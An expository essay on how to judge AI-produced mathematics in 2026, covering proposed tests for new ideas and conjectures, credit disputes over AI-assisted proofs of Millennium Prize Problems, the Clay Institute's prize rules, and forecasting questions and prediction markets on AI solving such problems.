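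Mohammed Abouzaid added that mathematicians judge a result partly by the questions it raises, and may be disappointed if it closes off a subject. The October proof that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist closed off one route to the twin prime conjecture, because mathematicians knew that if such zeros existed, there would be infinitely many twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13). "It's all moot now," Andrew Granville told Quanta Magazine. The proof was still a great achievement, so the number of new questions can't be the only measure of a result.

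### Discoveries that the AI chooses

Yang-Hui He, a mathematical physicist, and colleagues proposed the Birch test for AI-generated conjectures in 2024 and named it after the number theorist Bryan Birch. To pass, a conjecture must meet three conditions. It must be automatic, meaning that the AI produces it without human guidance. It must be interpretable, so that people can understand exactly what it means. And it must be non-trivial enough for experts to want to work on it.

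One of He's earlier discoveries shows why the first condition is hard to meet. In 2022 he and three colleagues used machine learning and found "murmurations", wave-like patterns in averages of numbers that describe elliptic curves. Number theorists understood the patterns and wanted to explain them, but people had decided which averages to plot.

Barkeshli and colleagues go further and list ten criteria for an agent that makes mathematical discoveries by itself. It should propose theorems and definitions, recognize which theorems don't follow easily from what it already knows, and pick out a few of its proposals as discoveries. It should give reasons for its choices and produce a research programme. The agent should also be able to add its discoveries to its knowledge and repeat the process, finding something new each time.

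The choosing matters because nearly all provable statements are worthless. Suppose an agent starts with $k$ true statements and, in each round, joins every pair from the previous round with "and". Ignoring small factors, the number of statements grows like

$$k,\;k^2,\;k^4,\;k^8,\;\dots,\;k^{2^j}$$

after $j$ rounds. Ten statements become about $10^{32}$ after five rounds, all of them true and none of them interesting.

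Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that an agent could value a discovery by how much it shortens other proofs. In a simple version, a definition that takes $d$ lines to state and saves $s$ lines in each of $m$ proofs shortens the whole library by

$$ms-d$$

lines. A computer can calculate this, but it would also reward convenient abbreviations, and it can't detect a concept whose main value is the questions it suggests.

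The agent that Barkeshli and colleagues propose doesn't have to discover anything new to humanity, only things that go beyond its starting knowledge. In the extreme case, it would start with only the axioms and the rules of deduction, and the test would be whether it came up with familiar concepts such as prime numbers and symmetry groups. This would largely solve the problem of contamination, as long as the agent hadn't been trained on human mathematics, which rules out today's language models. Barkeshli and colleagues also think that human mathematics, like the history of life, may partly be an accident. That would make a failure hard to interpret, because an agent that never came up with groups might have found something equally good.

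### How to test these milestones

Riehl named the judges for her test. The other tests still need a judge and a deadline, and the table gives one reasonable version of each test.

| Milestone | Judge | Period | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new idea or concept (Hairer) | Specialists who read AI and human papers without knowing which is which | One year to look for precedents | Every candidate idea has a clear precedent |
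| An interesting question (Williams) | Specialists who rank questions by AI and by people, again without knowing the source | Five years of follow-up | The AI's questions rank lower and lead nowhere |
| An original definition (Riehl) | Software, library maintainers, referees and editors | Until a journal decides | The journal rejects it as uninteresting |
| A conjecture that passes the Birch test | Experts in the field, with the full logs | Two years | A person guided the AI to it, or no expert wants to work on it |
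| Discoveries that the AI chooses | Specialists who compare its choices with a random sample of its rejected proposals | Several rounds | They prefer the rejected proposals, or later rounds add nothing |

The first two tests need human papers and questions for comparison. Most good papers contain no genuinely new concept, so an AI could fail Hairer's test and still do as well as a typical mathematician. Keeping the judges from guessing whether a text came from an AI or a human would also be difficult, because a specialist would soon recognize the models' habit of dwelling on easy steps.

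### Later use by other mathematicians

A panel can misjudge which ideas will matter, and the best way to correct it is to see which ones other mathematicians use. This takes time because people have to read the work, try the idea on their own problems, write a paper and wait for referees. If a fair count takes five years, models from 2026 can't be judged this way until 2031, when they will probably no longer be in use.

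Reuse was sometimes much faster in 2026. Quanta Magazine reported that related techniques solved other important problems within days of the unit distance disproof. That is good evidence that the proof contained a useful idea. The later versions of the Landau–Siegel proof are weaker evidence, because they mostly simplify one argument without applying it elsewhere.

Counting citations would exaggerate reuse. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines a future in which people ask a model to pick conjectures, settle them and check the work, and hardly anyone reads the results. He stresses that this isn't a prediction. Papers produced this way could cite one another in huge numbers. Even a shared method doesn't necessarily mean that one group learned from another. Litt notes that three groups found very similar proofs of a conjecture of Feige's almost simultaneously.

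A count can also miss valuable ideas. Bessis announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a conference talk, and hoped that a younger mathematician would develop it. He later realized that claiming the result had removed the incentive for anyone to write it up. OpenAI's hundreds of October results could have the same effect on a much larger scale.

A stricter count would include only cases where someone unconnected with the AI's developer needed the idea to prove something else. Formal libraries would make these cases easier to count, since they record which theorems depend on a definition. If Mathlib's maintainers accepted an AI's definition, anyone could check how many of other people's theorems relied on it.

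### Did the October results contain new ideas?

The mathematician Roman Sauer had long used a trick from ergodic theory, which studies the average behaviour of systems over time. The trick replaces a manifold, a space that looks flat close up, with a related object that is divided into layers. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer says he was stunned to find the trick and two papers based on it in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two completely different problems.

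Sauer is well placed to judge how surprising these uses were, though he wrote soon after the release. His example meets half of Hairer's demand, because using a known tool where an expert on it didn't expect it is arguably a new idea, but the concept came from people.

Other praise was more general. In a New York Times report, also published as The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that one of the October proofs would be "an instant Fields Medal" for a human. His remark is stronger evidence that the result is significant than that its ideas are new. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote of "clever new ideas" that people could use in many ways if they came to understand them. But he was writing within days of the release, and Henry Wilton, another contributor to *100+ reactions*,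 expected that checking and digesting the proofs he cared about would take months.

Alpöge chose the starting ideas for the Riemann proof himself, so it isn't a clear case of a new idea from AI. The clearest example of what Hairer asked for would be a concept that an AI introduced and mathematicians then adopted under its own name. No such concept seems to have become public by early December.

Hairer has said little about this since February. In June, after the unit distance disproof, he told Johnson, "Of course, everybody's impressed," but complained that AI proofs take a lot of effort to check and that AI doesn't write "in an honest way". He doesn't seem to have said publicly whether any later result contains the new idea he was looking for.

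Others did change their minds about what AI could do. Tim Santens had considered the quasi-Riemann hypothesis "complete science fiction", and Xiaolei Wu had expected such results in his field, group theory, to come about a year later. Neither said that AI could now choose good questions. In June, even OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Johnson that the models "don't have broader agendas". Claude did move to a subproblem of its own in August when it couldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis, but that was a very limited choice of question.

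### A comparison of AI and human papers

*AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on new questions. It compares AI texts with 58 human papers on the same 11 problems, using a separate classifier for each of six qualities. Ding trained one classifier to distinguish papers about open problems from ordinary research papers by their wording, then used it to score how much each text raised further questions.

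Ding matched each AI text with up to five human papers of similar length on the same problem. For each quality, the result is the average over the 11 problems of

$$\frac{\text{AI score}-\text{human score}}{\text{standard deviation of the human scores}}.$$

| Quality | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on solving the problem | +1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 |
| Links between fields | +0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 |
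| Generality | −0.12 | −0.50 to 0.23 |
| Assumptions and limits | −0.72 | −1.27 to −0.19 |
| Questions for later research | −1.09 | −1.90 to −0.39 |
| Explanation of methods | −1.18 | −1.85 to −0.53 |

The AI texts therefore focused on solving the problem and connecting fields, while the human papers explained more and raised more questions. This fits what Hairer and Williams have said. Each difference kept the same direction when Ding left out any one problem.

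But the comparison is biased because the human papers addressed problems that AI was later reported to have solved or advanced, so they naturally had more unfinished work to describe. Human papers that had settled similar conjectures would be a fairer comparison. Ding also had complete original AI texts for only five problems and otherwise relied on structured summaries, which may leave out explanations of method. The signs were the same in those five, but that check doesn't correct for the choice of human papers.

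Ding points out that the scores describe how the texts present research, not how anyone thought. An AI might raise more questions if asked to. Williams's test would still be needed to judge whether those questions were any good.

### A proof that no one can read yet

The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the hardest case for anyone who values understanding. Alpöge has since admitted that his figure of more than 250,000 pages for a written version was a joke, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The real length is about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge bets that most of it is unnecessary. A mathematician who read 20 pages a day would need more than eight years to finish it.

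Riehl also has a test for this situation, in which an AI summarizes a formal proof in ordinary language, with links to the code, and whoever wrote the formal proof judges the summary. Alpöge and Claude wrote this one, but Alpöge says he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument, so a panel of number theorists would have to judge instead. The panel could ask what would go wrong without each main step and check the answers against the code.

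Peter Sarnak of Princeton offers a simpler standard. He told Xinhua (*Acclaimed mathematician stresses human understanding of math in AI era*, 2026) that the hypothesis has been "verified", and that he calls something a theorem only if people can understand it, explain it and "put it in a lecture". A milestone based on this standard could require someone other than Alpöge to present the whole proof in a lecture course to number theorists who are free to interrupt. The milestone would be missed if nobody could do so by an agreed date.

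People who read a written proof may be studying a different argument from the one the computer checked. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. Torres also recounts that on the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

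AI can also help people understand mathematics. Ben Green found a simpler Landau–Siegel proof with OpenAI's Astra, and says of it that "no human originality is claimed". Others then used Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to improve the proof. If a mathematician of Green's standing understands a subject better because of an AI, the AI has probably advanced human understanding in Thurston's sense. That advance may be clearer here than in the Riemann proof, although the Riemann hypothesis is far more famous.

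### Have mathematicians moved the goalposts?

Some mathematicians suspect that their profession began to emphasize concepts and understanding only when AI began to prove its theorems. Wu noticed in October that people were still calling the solved problems in their fields unimportant. Sauer warned against retreating to whatever currently seems human about mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues that many recent statements confuse fears about jobs with the aim of research.

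The dates answer much of the charge:

- 1994: Thurston makes human understanding the purpose of mathematics.
- 2024: He and colleagues propose the Birch test.
- 2025: Hairer says that AI doesn't create new ideas, and Riehl's tests are online by December.
- February 2026: Hairer asks for a genuinely new idea or concept, and Williams separates finding the question from answering it.
- June 2026: Peter Scholze, a Fields Medallist, says in a statement from the University of Edinburgh that the goal of research is human understanding.
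- August 2026: Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes theorems and proofs as the "residue" of mathematical work and human understanding as its product.
- November 2026: Sarnak withholds the word "theorem" from the Riemann hypothesis. De Toffoli and Duede argue that its Lean code isn't a proof.

The first four entries predate the unit distance disproof in May. Barkeshli and colleagues wrote after First Proof's first round, but they demanded autonomous discovery, which was more ambitious than anything AI had done, so their demand is hardly a retreat. Scholze and Collas made their statements later but repeated Thurston's view.

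The November statements are stricter than Thurston's. He wanted understanding in addition to the knowledge that a theorem is true, whereas Sarnak, who admitted that he was "being very picky", says that without understanding it isn't a theorem. This isn't entirely new either, because Riehl had already proposed that a machine's text should not count as a proof until expert referees had vetted it. But somebody who at first said only "prove the Riemann hypothesis", and now adds that the proof must fit into a lecture, has changed the criterion after setting it.

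The charge is more convincing when it concerns what mathematicians reward. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) describes a professional culture centred on priority and publication records. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, Brune and van Erven (2026) write that journals, careers and prizes developed around correct proofs of hard results because these used to be scarce. They add that solving problems was always a proxy for insight and new concepts. That may be true, but the profession relied heavily on the proxy while only humans could do well on it. Kontorovich still applies that older standard in the remark about the Fields Medal.

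Even a criterion stated early can become stricter without any change in its wording. Almost every idea has some precedent, so a skeptic can always decide that the latest one isn't "genuinely new". Hairer could guard against this by naming a few human papers that only just meet his standard, before the next AI result comes out.

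## Who gets the credit

Many milestones ask what an AI did, and for the biggest results of 2026 people disagree about exactly that. Their arguments often mix four disputes:

- Human against machine: how much of the proof came from the AI, and how much from the person working with it?
- One team against another: who finished first, and did either team know what the other was doing?
- The new proof against earlier work: how much does it owe to ideas that other people had already published?
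- The company against the user: did a company's model benefit from unpublished work that someone had typed into it?

The Navier–Stokes proof raised all four at once, which is partly why the quarrel over it was so hard to follow.

### Two teams and the Navier–Stokes problem

Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked together privately for about a year, using Claude, OpenAI's Codex and other models. Neither man's employer officially backed the project. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) give most of the dates:

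- 15 August: Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain a forced blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. They verify it in Lean a week later.
- 1 September: OpenAI's researchers hear a rumour that someone has solved two Millennium Prize Problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones.
- 3 September: Buckmaster, who has heard that news of his progress reached OpenAI, writes to a mathematician there. OpenAI asks for details and offers computing power.
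- 5 September: OpenAI's agents finish a proof for Navier–Stokes, 88 hours after the first of them started.
- 6 September: OpenAI completes the Lean version, and its researchers speak with Buckmaster.
- 7 September: just before midnight, Buckmaster and Alpöge release their Euler result.
- 8 September: OpenAI announces its Navier–Stokes proof about 12 hours later.

Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had found out about the pair's progress and adopted their method. Buckmaster was suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else working on forced blowups. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied the allegation at a press briefing on 8 September: "We did not use their prompt or models or proof." OpenAI acknowledges that the pair got the forced Euler result first and claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself. It also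 says its agents solved a different version of the Euler problem, without a force.

The two sides also disagree about what they said in private. Buckmaster alleges that Bubeck twice proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible paper because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck denies trying to remove Alpöge's credit for his own work but says Alpöge's job complicated any authorship of OpenAI's separate proof. He apologized for asking Buckmaster why he would ruin his career by going public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the team had acted with integrity and generosity. When The Pioneer reported this on 12 September, no independent inquiry had publicly established which account was right.

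The dates give each side some support. By OpenAI's figures, its agents started on 1 or 2 September, 88 hours before some time on 5 September, so they were already running when Buckmaster wrote. But OpenAI also says it started because of a rumour that turned out to be about him and Alpöge, so the timing of its attempt was not independent of their work.

The rumour may have contained very little mathematics. OpenAI says it gave separate groups of agents the four official versions of the problem, two of which include a force. That would explain, without any leak, why the agents tried a forced blowup. Howlett reports that OpenAI's proof follows a method similar to the pair's, but this doesn't prove copying, because both teams could have taken the method from the same published papers. OpenAI's agents could read a saved copy of the internet. The full logs would be better evidence, but OpenAI had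 not released them by 12 September.

### The drafts in Codex

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. A model trained on those drafts might have learned from them even if no one at OpenAI did anything wrong. Buckmaster raised this possibility but did not accuse the company of it.

On 8 September OpenAI wrote that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's usage had helped improve its models, but couldn't rule it out. Within days the company said an investigation had found that the pair's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system. That period includes the breakthrough of 15 August but leaves out most of the year before, when the pair were working through the literature and improving preliminary results. The Pioneer notes that the materials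 behind the investigation are not public either, so outsiders cannot check the finding.

A literature search can't detect this form of contamination, because the drafts were never published. The same worry had come up in August, after OpenAI released its ten results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that researchers in the field suggested key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. Nobody has publicly shown that this happened in either case. An outside auditor with access to the training data could look for the drafts, but it would still be hard to determine whether the model had used them. Prevention is easier, because mathematicians can insist on a service that keeps no data, as First Proof did in June.

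### Earlier work and the Yang–Mills proof

The physicist David Gross chairs the committee that reviewed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof. On 3 November the committee was still checking whether the formal definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that the submission had passed their tests, but that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited."

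The criticism is credible because the committee accepted the proof and had no obvious reason to belittle it. OpenAI itself had approached the committee, and the review covered attribution as well as correctness. But in its statement, the committee didn't name the neglected authors or say which steps they had anticipated. The fault could be a few missing citations, or somebody else could have had the main idea. The committee plans to recruit experts and continue reviewing attribution.

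In the Navier–Stokes case, it is clear whose earlier work mattered. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. Martínez-Zoroa pioneered the techniques in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Córdoba supervised. By 2023 they had constructed a blowup for a version of the Euler equations from an infinite cascade of layers. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the forces added up to a rough one, and the Millennium problem requires a smooth one. Both teams appear to have found ways round this.

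Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa supplied the strategy that both OpenAI and Buckmaster's team relied on. They belong to neither team, so even a correct ruling on credit between the two would leave them out. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster said Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. The main text of OpenAI's announcement mentions Jean Leray's work from 1934 but does not mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa.

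### Alpöge, Claude and Masullo

For the Riemann hypothesis, the main question is how to divide the credit between Alpöge, who chose the starting ideas, and Claude, which by his account did much of the rest. Companies and mathematicians have no shared convention for this, so the names on a result don't reliably show who did the mathematics. OpenAI credited its 722 October manuscripts to "OpenAI", with no human authors, while Alpöge announced the Riemann proof under his own name and described Claude as his partner.

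*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* suggests dividing credit by contribution to human understanding. Most would go to the people who understand a solution and explain it to others, less to those who used the AI to find it, and far less to those who built the tools. By this standard, most of the credit for the Riemann proof is still available, because nobody has explained it yet. The standard is reasonable for rewarding exposition, but it would be an odd way to decide who discovered something.

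Alessandro Masullo is also a rival for the credit. His 940-page manuscript, written without AI, appeared on the same day as Alpöge's announcement. Mowshowitz describes it as a separate potential proof that is, by Masullo's own account, far from ready.

Mathematicians usually credit the first complete and correct proof, and only Alpöge and Claude have one. If Masullo repairs his proof, it could still be extremely valuable, since people might learn more from 940 readable pages than from 17 million lines of code. But if AI models find the gaps he fills, it might be hard to keep calling it a proof without AI.

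### How the Clay rules work

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each Millennium Prize Problem, so it may have to rule on some of these disputes. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) contains the current rules, which date from September 2018. A solution has to pass four stages:

1. Publication. A complete solution has to appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. The institute can relax its conditions if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct.
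2. A waiting period. At least two years must pass after publication.
3. General acceptance. The institute decides whether mathematicians around the world accept the solution. It can consider independent articles and books, conferences, and other awards.
4. Examination. If the institute thinks the solution merits it, a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the area, examines it and reports back. The institute then decides whether to award a prize.

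The two-year wait starts at publication, and releasing a Lean file probably doesn't count as publication. Even if a journal printed the Riemann proof in January 2027, the institute could not award the prize before January 2029. OpenAI's Yang–Mills result can't win as it stands, because the rules require a complete solution and the result doesn't include the mass gap.

The only Millennium Prize awarded so far went to Grigori Perelman in 2010, for a proof of the Poincaré conjecture that he had put online in 2002 (Naru News, *What are the Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). He turned the money down, partly because he thought Richard Hamilton, whose methods he had built on, deserved as much credit. Disputes over how to divide credit between a new proof and the work it builds on are thus older than AI mathematics.

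### What the Clay rules leave open

The rules allow "any person" to receive a prize, apart from certain people connected with the institute, but don't define "person". A provision for solvers' heirs suggests that the drafters had humans in mind. The rules don't specify whether a company can win, or whether someone who only prompted an AI counts as a solver. They also don't cover a mathematician who turns a machine's proof into a readable paper that a journal publishes. That could easily happen with the Riemann hypothesis, and whoever published the solution might then have contributed nothing to its discovery.

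The institute can also reward earlier work. It promises to give "special attention" to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that others had already published, and it can mention those people in the citation or include them in the award. In a Mastodon post about this rule, theHigherGeometer (2026) imagined the Navier–Stokes prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa because the institute can't give it to an AI. This is more plausible than it sounds. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize, though nobody can formally claim one, since the institute accepts no submissions and chooses the recipients itself.

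If the institute can't settle who deserves the credit, it can award nobody the million dollars, even if mathematicians agree that the problem is solved. It can reconsider if new information comes to light, but only after another two years. Its deliberations normally stay secret for fifty years, and solvers are not entitled to an explanation. The prize is therefore unlikely to settle a public argument over credit, even if the institute chooses well.

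The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet decided what to do. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (11 September 2026) said the Navier-Stokes problem had "apparently been settled" and called the institute's own process "deliberately unhurried". Its president, Martin Bridson, has since said of the Riemann prize, "We haven't decided", and described the rules as coming from "a pre-AI era" (Forshaw, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, 2026).

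The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) acknowledges that computers and formal verification were far less developed when the institute wrote the rules, but maintains that the principles of correctness and broad acceptance "that flows from understanding" remain valid. The 2018 rules require general acceptance but don't mention understanding. The update apparently makes explicit the institute's view that acceptance requires understanding, a requirement the Riemann proof doesn't yet meet.

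### Which milestones depend on the credit?

The table shows whether new evidence in each dispute could change the verdict on a milestone.

| Milestone | Human or machine | Which team was first | Debt to earlier published work | Use of private drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The theorem is now known | No | No | No | No |
| An AI can prove such a theorem alone | Yes | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| An AI had a new idea | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
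| An AI proved it before any human | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Someone wins the Clay prize | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly |

If Masullo turned out to have finished a correct proof in October, the Riemann hypothesis would be exactly as well established as it is now. The evidence of Claude's ability would also be unchanged, provided that neither Claude nor Alpöge had seen the manuscript. Only the claim that a proof involving AI came first would be false. An earlier proof by someone else therefore rules out milestones about priority but not milestones about ability.

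Suppose an auditor found the missing step of the Navier–Stokes proof in Buckmaster's Codex drafts, and evidence that the model had learned it from them. The theorem would still be true and the Lean proof still valid. But OpenAI's system would have completed an argument that its users had largely worked out, so it could no longer count as having solved the problem alone, and the result would not be evidence that it had produced a new idea. The dispute over user data can therefore change the assessment of the system's achievement far more than the dispute over the timing of the announcements.

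Reliance on published work matters less for autonomy, because human mathematicians build on the literature too. Nobody would reject the unit distance paper for using Golod and Shafarevich's theorem. The exception is when almost the whole answer was already in print, as with some of the First Proof solutions. Such reliance matters much more in a test for new ideas, and the Yang–Mills proof can't really pass one until the committee explains what the earlier authors had done.

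How independently OpenAI's agents worked is a separate question from who has priority. OpenAI says its staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass the most useful insights from one group to another. Because the insights came from the agents, the work might still count as essentially autonomous on Feng and colleagues' scale, but it would fail a milestone that allowed no human direction during the run.

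Counts of solved problems hardly depend on who gets the credit. djbinder's figure of 32 out of 100 includes problems that people and AI solved together. Crediting one of these to a university instead of OpenAI would not change the total, only how much of it could be used as evidence about AI.

### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is a contribution statement. The *Annals* already requires one, and the Leiden Declaration, published in June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, called for disclosure, proper attribution and human responsibility, among other things. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* includes a good example, a one-paragraph declaration of "human usage and AI usage". It says that the author wrote most of the text, and that AI tools generated the tables and figures under his direction and helped him find references and correct his grammar.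 A similar paragraph for a proof could say who chose the problem, who suggested the approach and who found each main lemma. Such statements rely on honesty and memory, though, and a user can't declare what a model learned from someone else's drafts.

Published logs would provide a check. OpenAI offered to let Buckmaster and Alpöge see all its prompts, which would have helped to establish how much direction its staff gave. The complete record is much larger. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, which would take one person more than 700 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. Researchers could still search the logs for a particular lemma to find out when it first appeared and what the agents had been reading. But the logs wouldn't include the model's training data, so the company would also have to let an auditor examine that.

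Advance registration of attempts could settle many arguments about dates. A team can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a file, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but lets anyone confirm later that the file existed on that day. Buckmaster and Alpöge could have registered their Lean proof on 22 August and then taken their time over the paper. If OpenAI had registered its list of problems on 1 September, nobody would have to take its word for the starting date. A register would also record failed attempts, which would help in calculating a success rate. However, the fingerprint has to hide the subject. OpenAI launched its attempt after hearing a rumour, and a public notice that someone had made progress on Navier–Stokes would have been a clearer signal than the rumour.

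The Yang–Mills committee tried holding a result back while it checked the mathematics and the attribution. This was controversial, and on 25 November it released everything it still had, marking each item as unassessed. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay would be useful, so that a proof appears with an account of what it establishes. They want the physics community to agree on the policy first, preferably through a professional society. A short delay seems worthwhile when a result rests on decades of other people's work, as long as someone other than the company decides when it ends.

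Some mathematicians think the incentives have to change. On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, signed a declaration complaining that races between companies reward fast announcements over readable arguments, attribution and careful review. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* asks people not to use AI to scoop one another. In *Open problems, open mathematics*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Auffinger (2026) writes that colleagues have told him they will stop posting preprints, and that trainees are rushing out papers for fear that others will quickly carry out strategies the trainees have already outlined.

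Auffinger points to genetics as a field that deliberately changed its habits. During the Human Genome Project, the Bermuda Principles called for the rapid public release of DNA sequences. The later Fort Lauderdale Agreement was meant to ensure that the people who produced the data still got recognition, and it also gave responsibilities to users and funding agencies. An idea for a proof is harder to track than a DNA sequence, because someone can use the idea without copying any text. Auffinger doesn't know what the equivalent for mathematics would be, and for now he advises his students to be extra careful about sharing unfinished work.

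## Forecasts, prediction markets and bets

Disputes over credit also matter to forecasters, because many of their questions depend on whether a person or an AI did the work. Forecasters predict either whether a milestone will be reached by a deadline or when it will be reached. Each question has written terms, called resolution criteria, that determine the answer. These can differ so much from the question's headline that a forecaster is right about one and wrong about the other.

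### Who has to solve it, and who has to agree

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys the same group of experts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organizations. LEAP also has a separate group of superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In 2025 LEAP asked how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040.

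"Substantially assist" allows for a lot of human help. It applies if five mathematicians who specialize in the field would agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". But for a problem to count as solved, the Clay Mathematics Institute has to recognize the solution, as Dan Mayland, who also works on LEAP, explains in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Because Clay has a two-year wait, recognition by the end of 2027 would have required publication by the end of 2025. Mayland therefore put the chance for 2027 at 2%, almost regardless of what he thought AI could do.

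Surveys of AI researchers have asked about ordinary research instead of famous problems. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked when AI would "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems "publishable in top mathematics journals today". The AI also had to come up with the theorems. The respondents' combined forecast was roughly four decades. A single spectacular proof would not meet this standard, because the AI has to prove such theorems routinely. Most of the results of 2026 would not count either, because people supplied the statements.

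Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has a stricter question about the Millennium problems. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI working independently and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Mantic, a site that displays play-money markets from Manifold, shows several other versions:

- Mantic's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* requires people to credit the AI as "the principal solver", but does not require recognition by the Clay institute.
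- Mantic's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* depends on which proof became public first.
- Mantic's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* would have counted an AI that merely wrote out a human's proof by the end of 2025.

Kalshi, an exchange where people in the United States trade on future events with real money, has a market on when the next Millennium Prize will be awarded. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* reproduces the rules, which require an official announcement from the Clay Mathematics Institute but don't mention AI.

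The table compares the terms with the events of 2026.

| Question | Who has to solve it | What confirms the solution | Met by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | AI, or people with substantial help from AI | Recognition by the Clay institute | Not yet |
| Metaculus, independent AI | An AI working independently | A peer-reviewed journal | Not yet |
| Manifold, before 2032 | AI as the principal solver | A peer-reviewed journal and general acceptance | Not yet |
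| Manifold, OpenAI and Riemann | OpenAI, before anyone else | Strong evidence that the proof is valid | No, because Alpöge of Anthropic was first |
| Kalshi, next prize | Anyone | An official award | Not yet |

By then, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and done much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis, but none of the five questions could resolve to yes.

### What forecasters expected

These are the main forecasts, in order:

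- January 2025: Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* stands at 58%, with 182 forecasters. The solver doesn't have to be an AI.
- July 2025: Metaculus users expect a resolution of the Riemann hypothesis in April 2044, according to a list of related questions beside casens's *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021).
- November 2025: LEAP publishes its experts' median forecast of a 60% chance that AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. The median for 2030 is about 20%, among both experts and superforecasters.
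- November 2025: isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), another Metaculus question, stands at 38%.
- June 2026: Kalshi's prices imply a 38% chance of another Millennium Prize before 2030.
- July 2026: the Metaculus date for the Riemann hypothesis is still in the 2040s, as Mowshowitz reports.
- October 2026: Terence Tao suggests 2050 for the Riemann hypothesis, according to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*.
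- Mid-November 2026: the Metaculus date is 2035, days before Alpöge announces the proof.

A quarter of LEAP's experts gave a chance above 81% for 2040, and another quarter gave one below 30%. Mayland's forecasts of 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040 were well above the median.

The Metaculus dates are medians, so on their own they give a misleading impression of how confident people were. In July 2025 the middle half of the forecast for the Riemann hypothesis ran from June 2030 to February 2075, which left a 25% chance of a date before June 2030. The actual date was therefore surprising, but still possible under the forecast. Tao's guess is harder to assess because he gave only a single year, with no range to show how likely he thought an earlier proof was.

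Kalshi has a real-money market on whether anyone will resolve P versus NP before 2028. After the Riemann proof, its price rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week, according to the writer Patrick McKenzie, whom Mowshowitz quotes.

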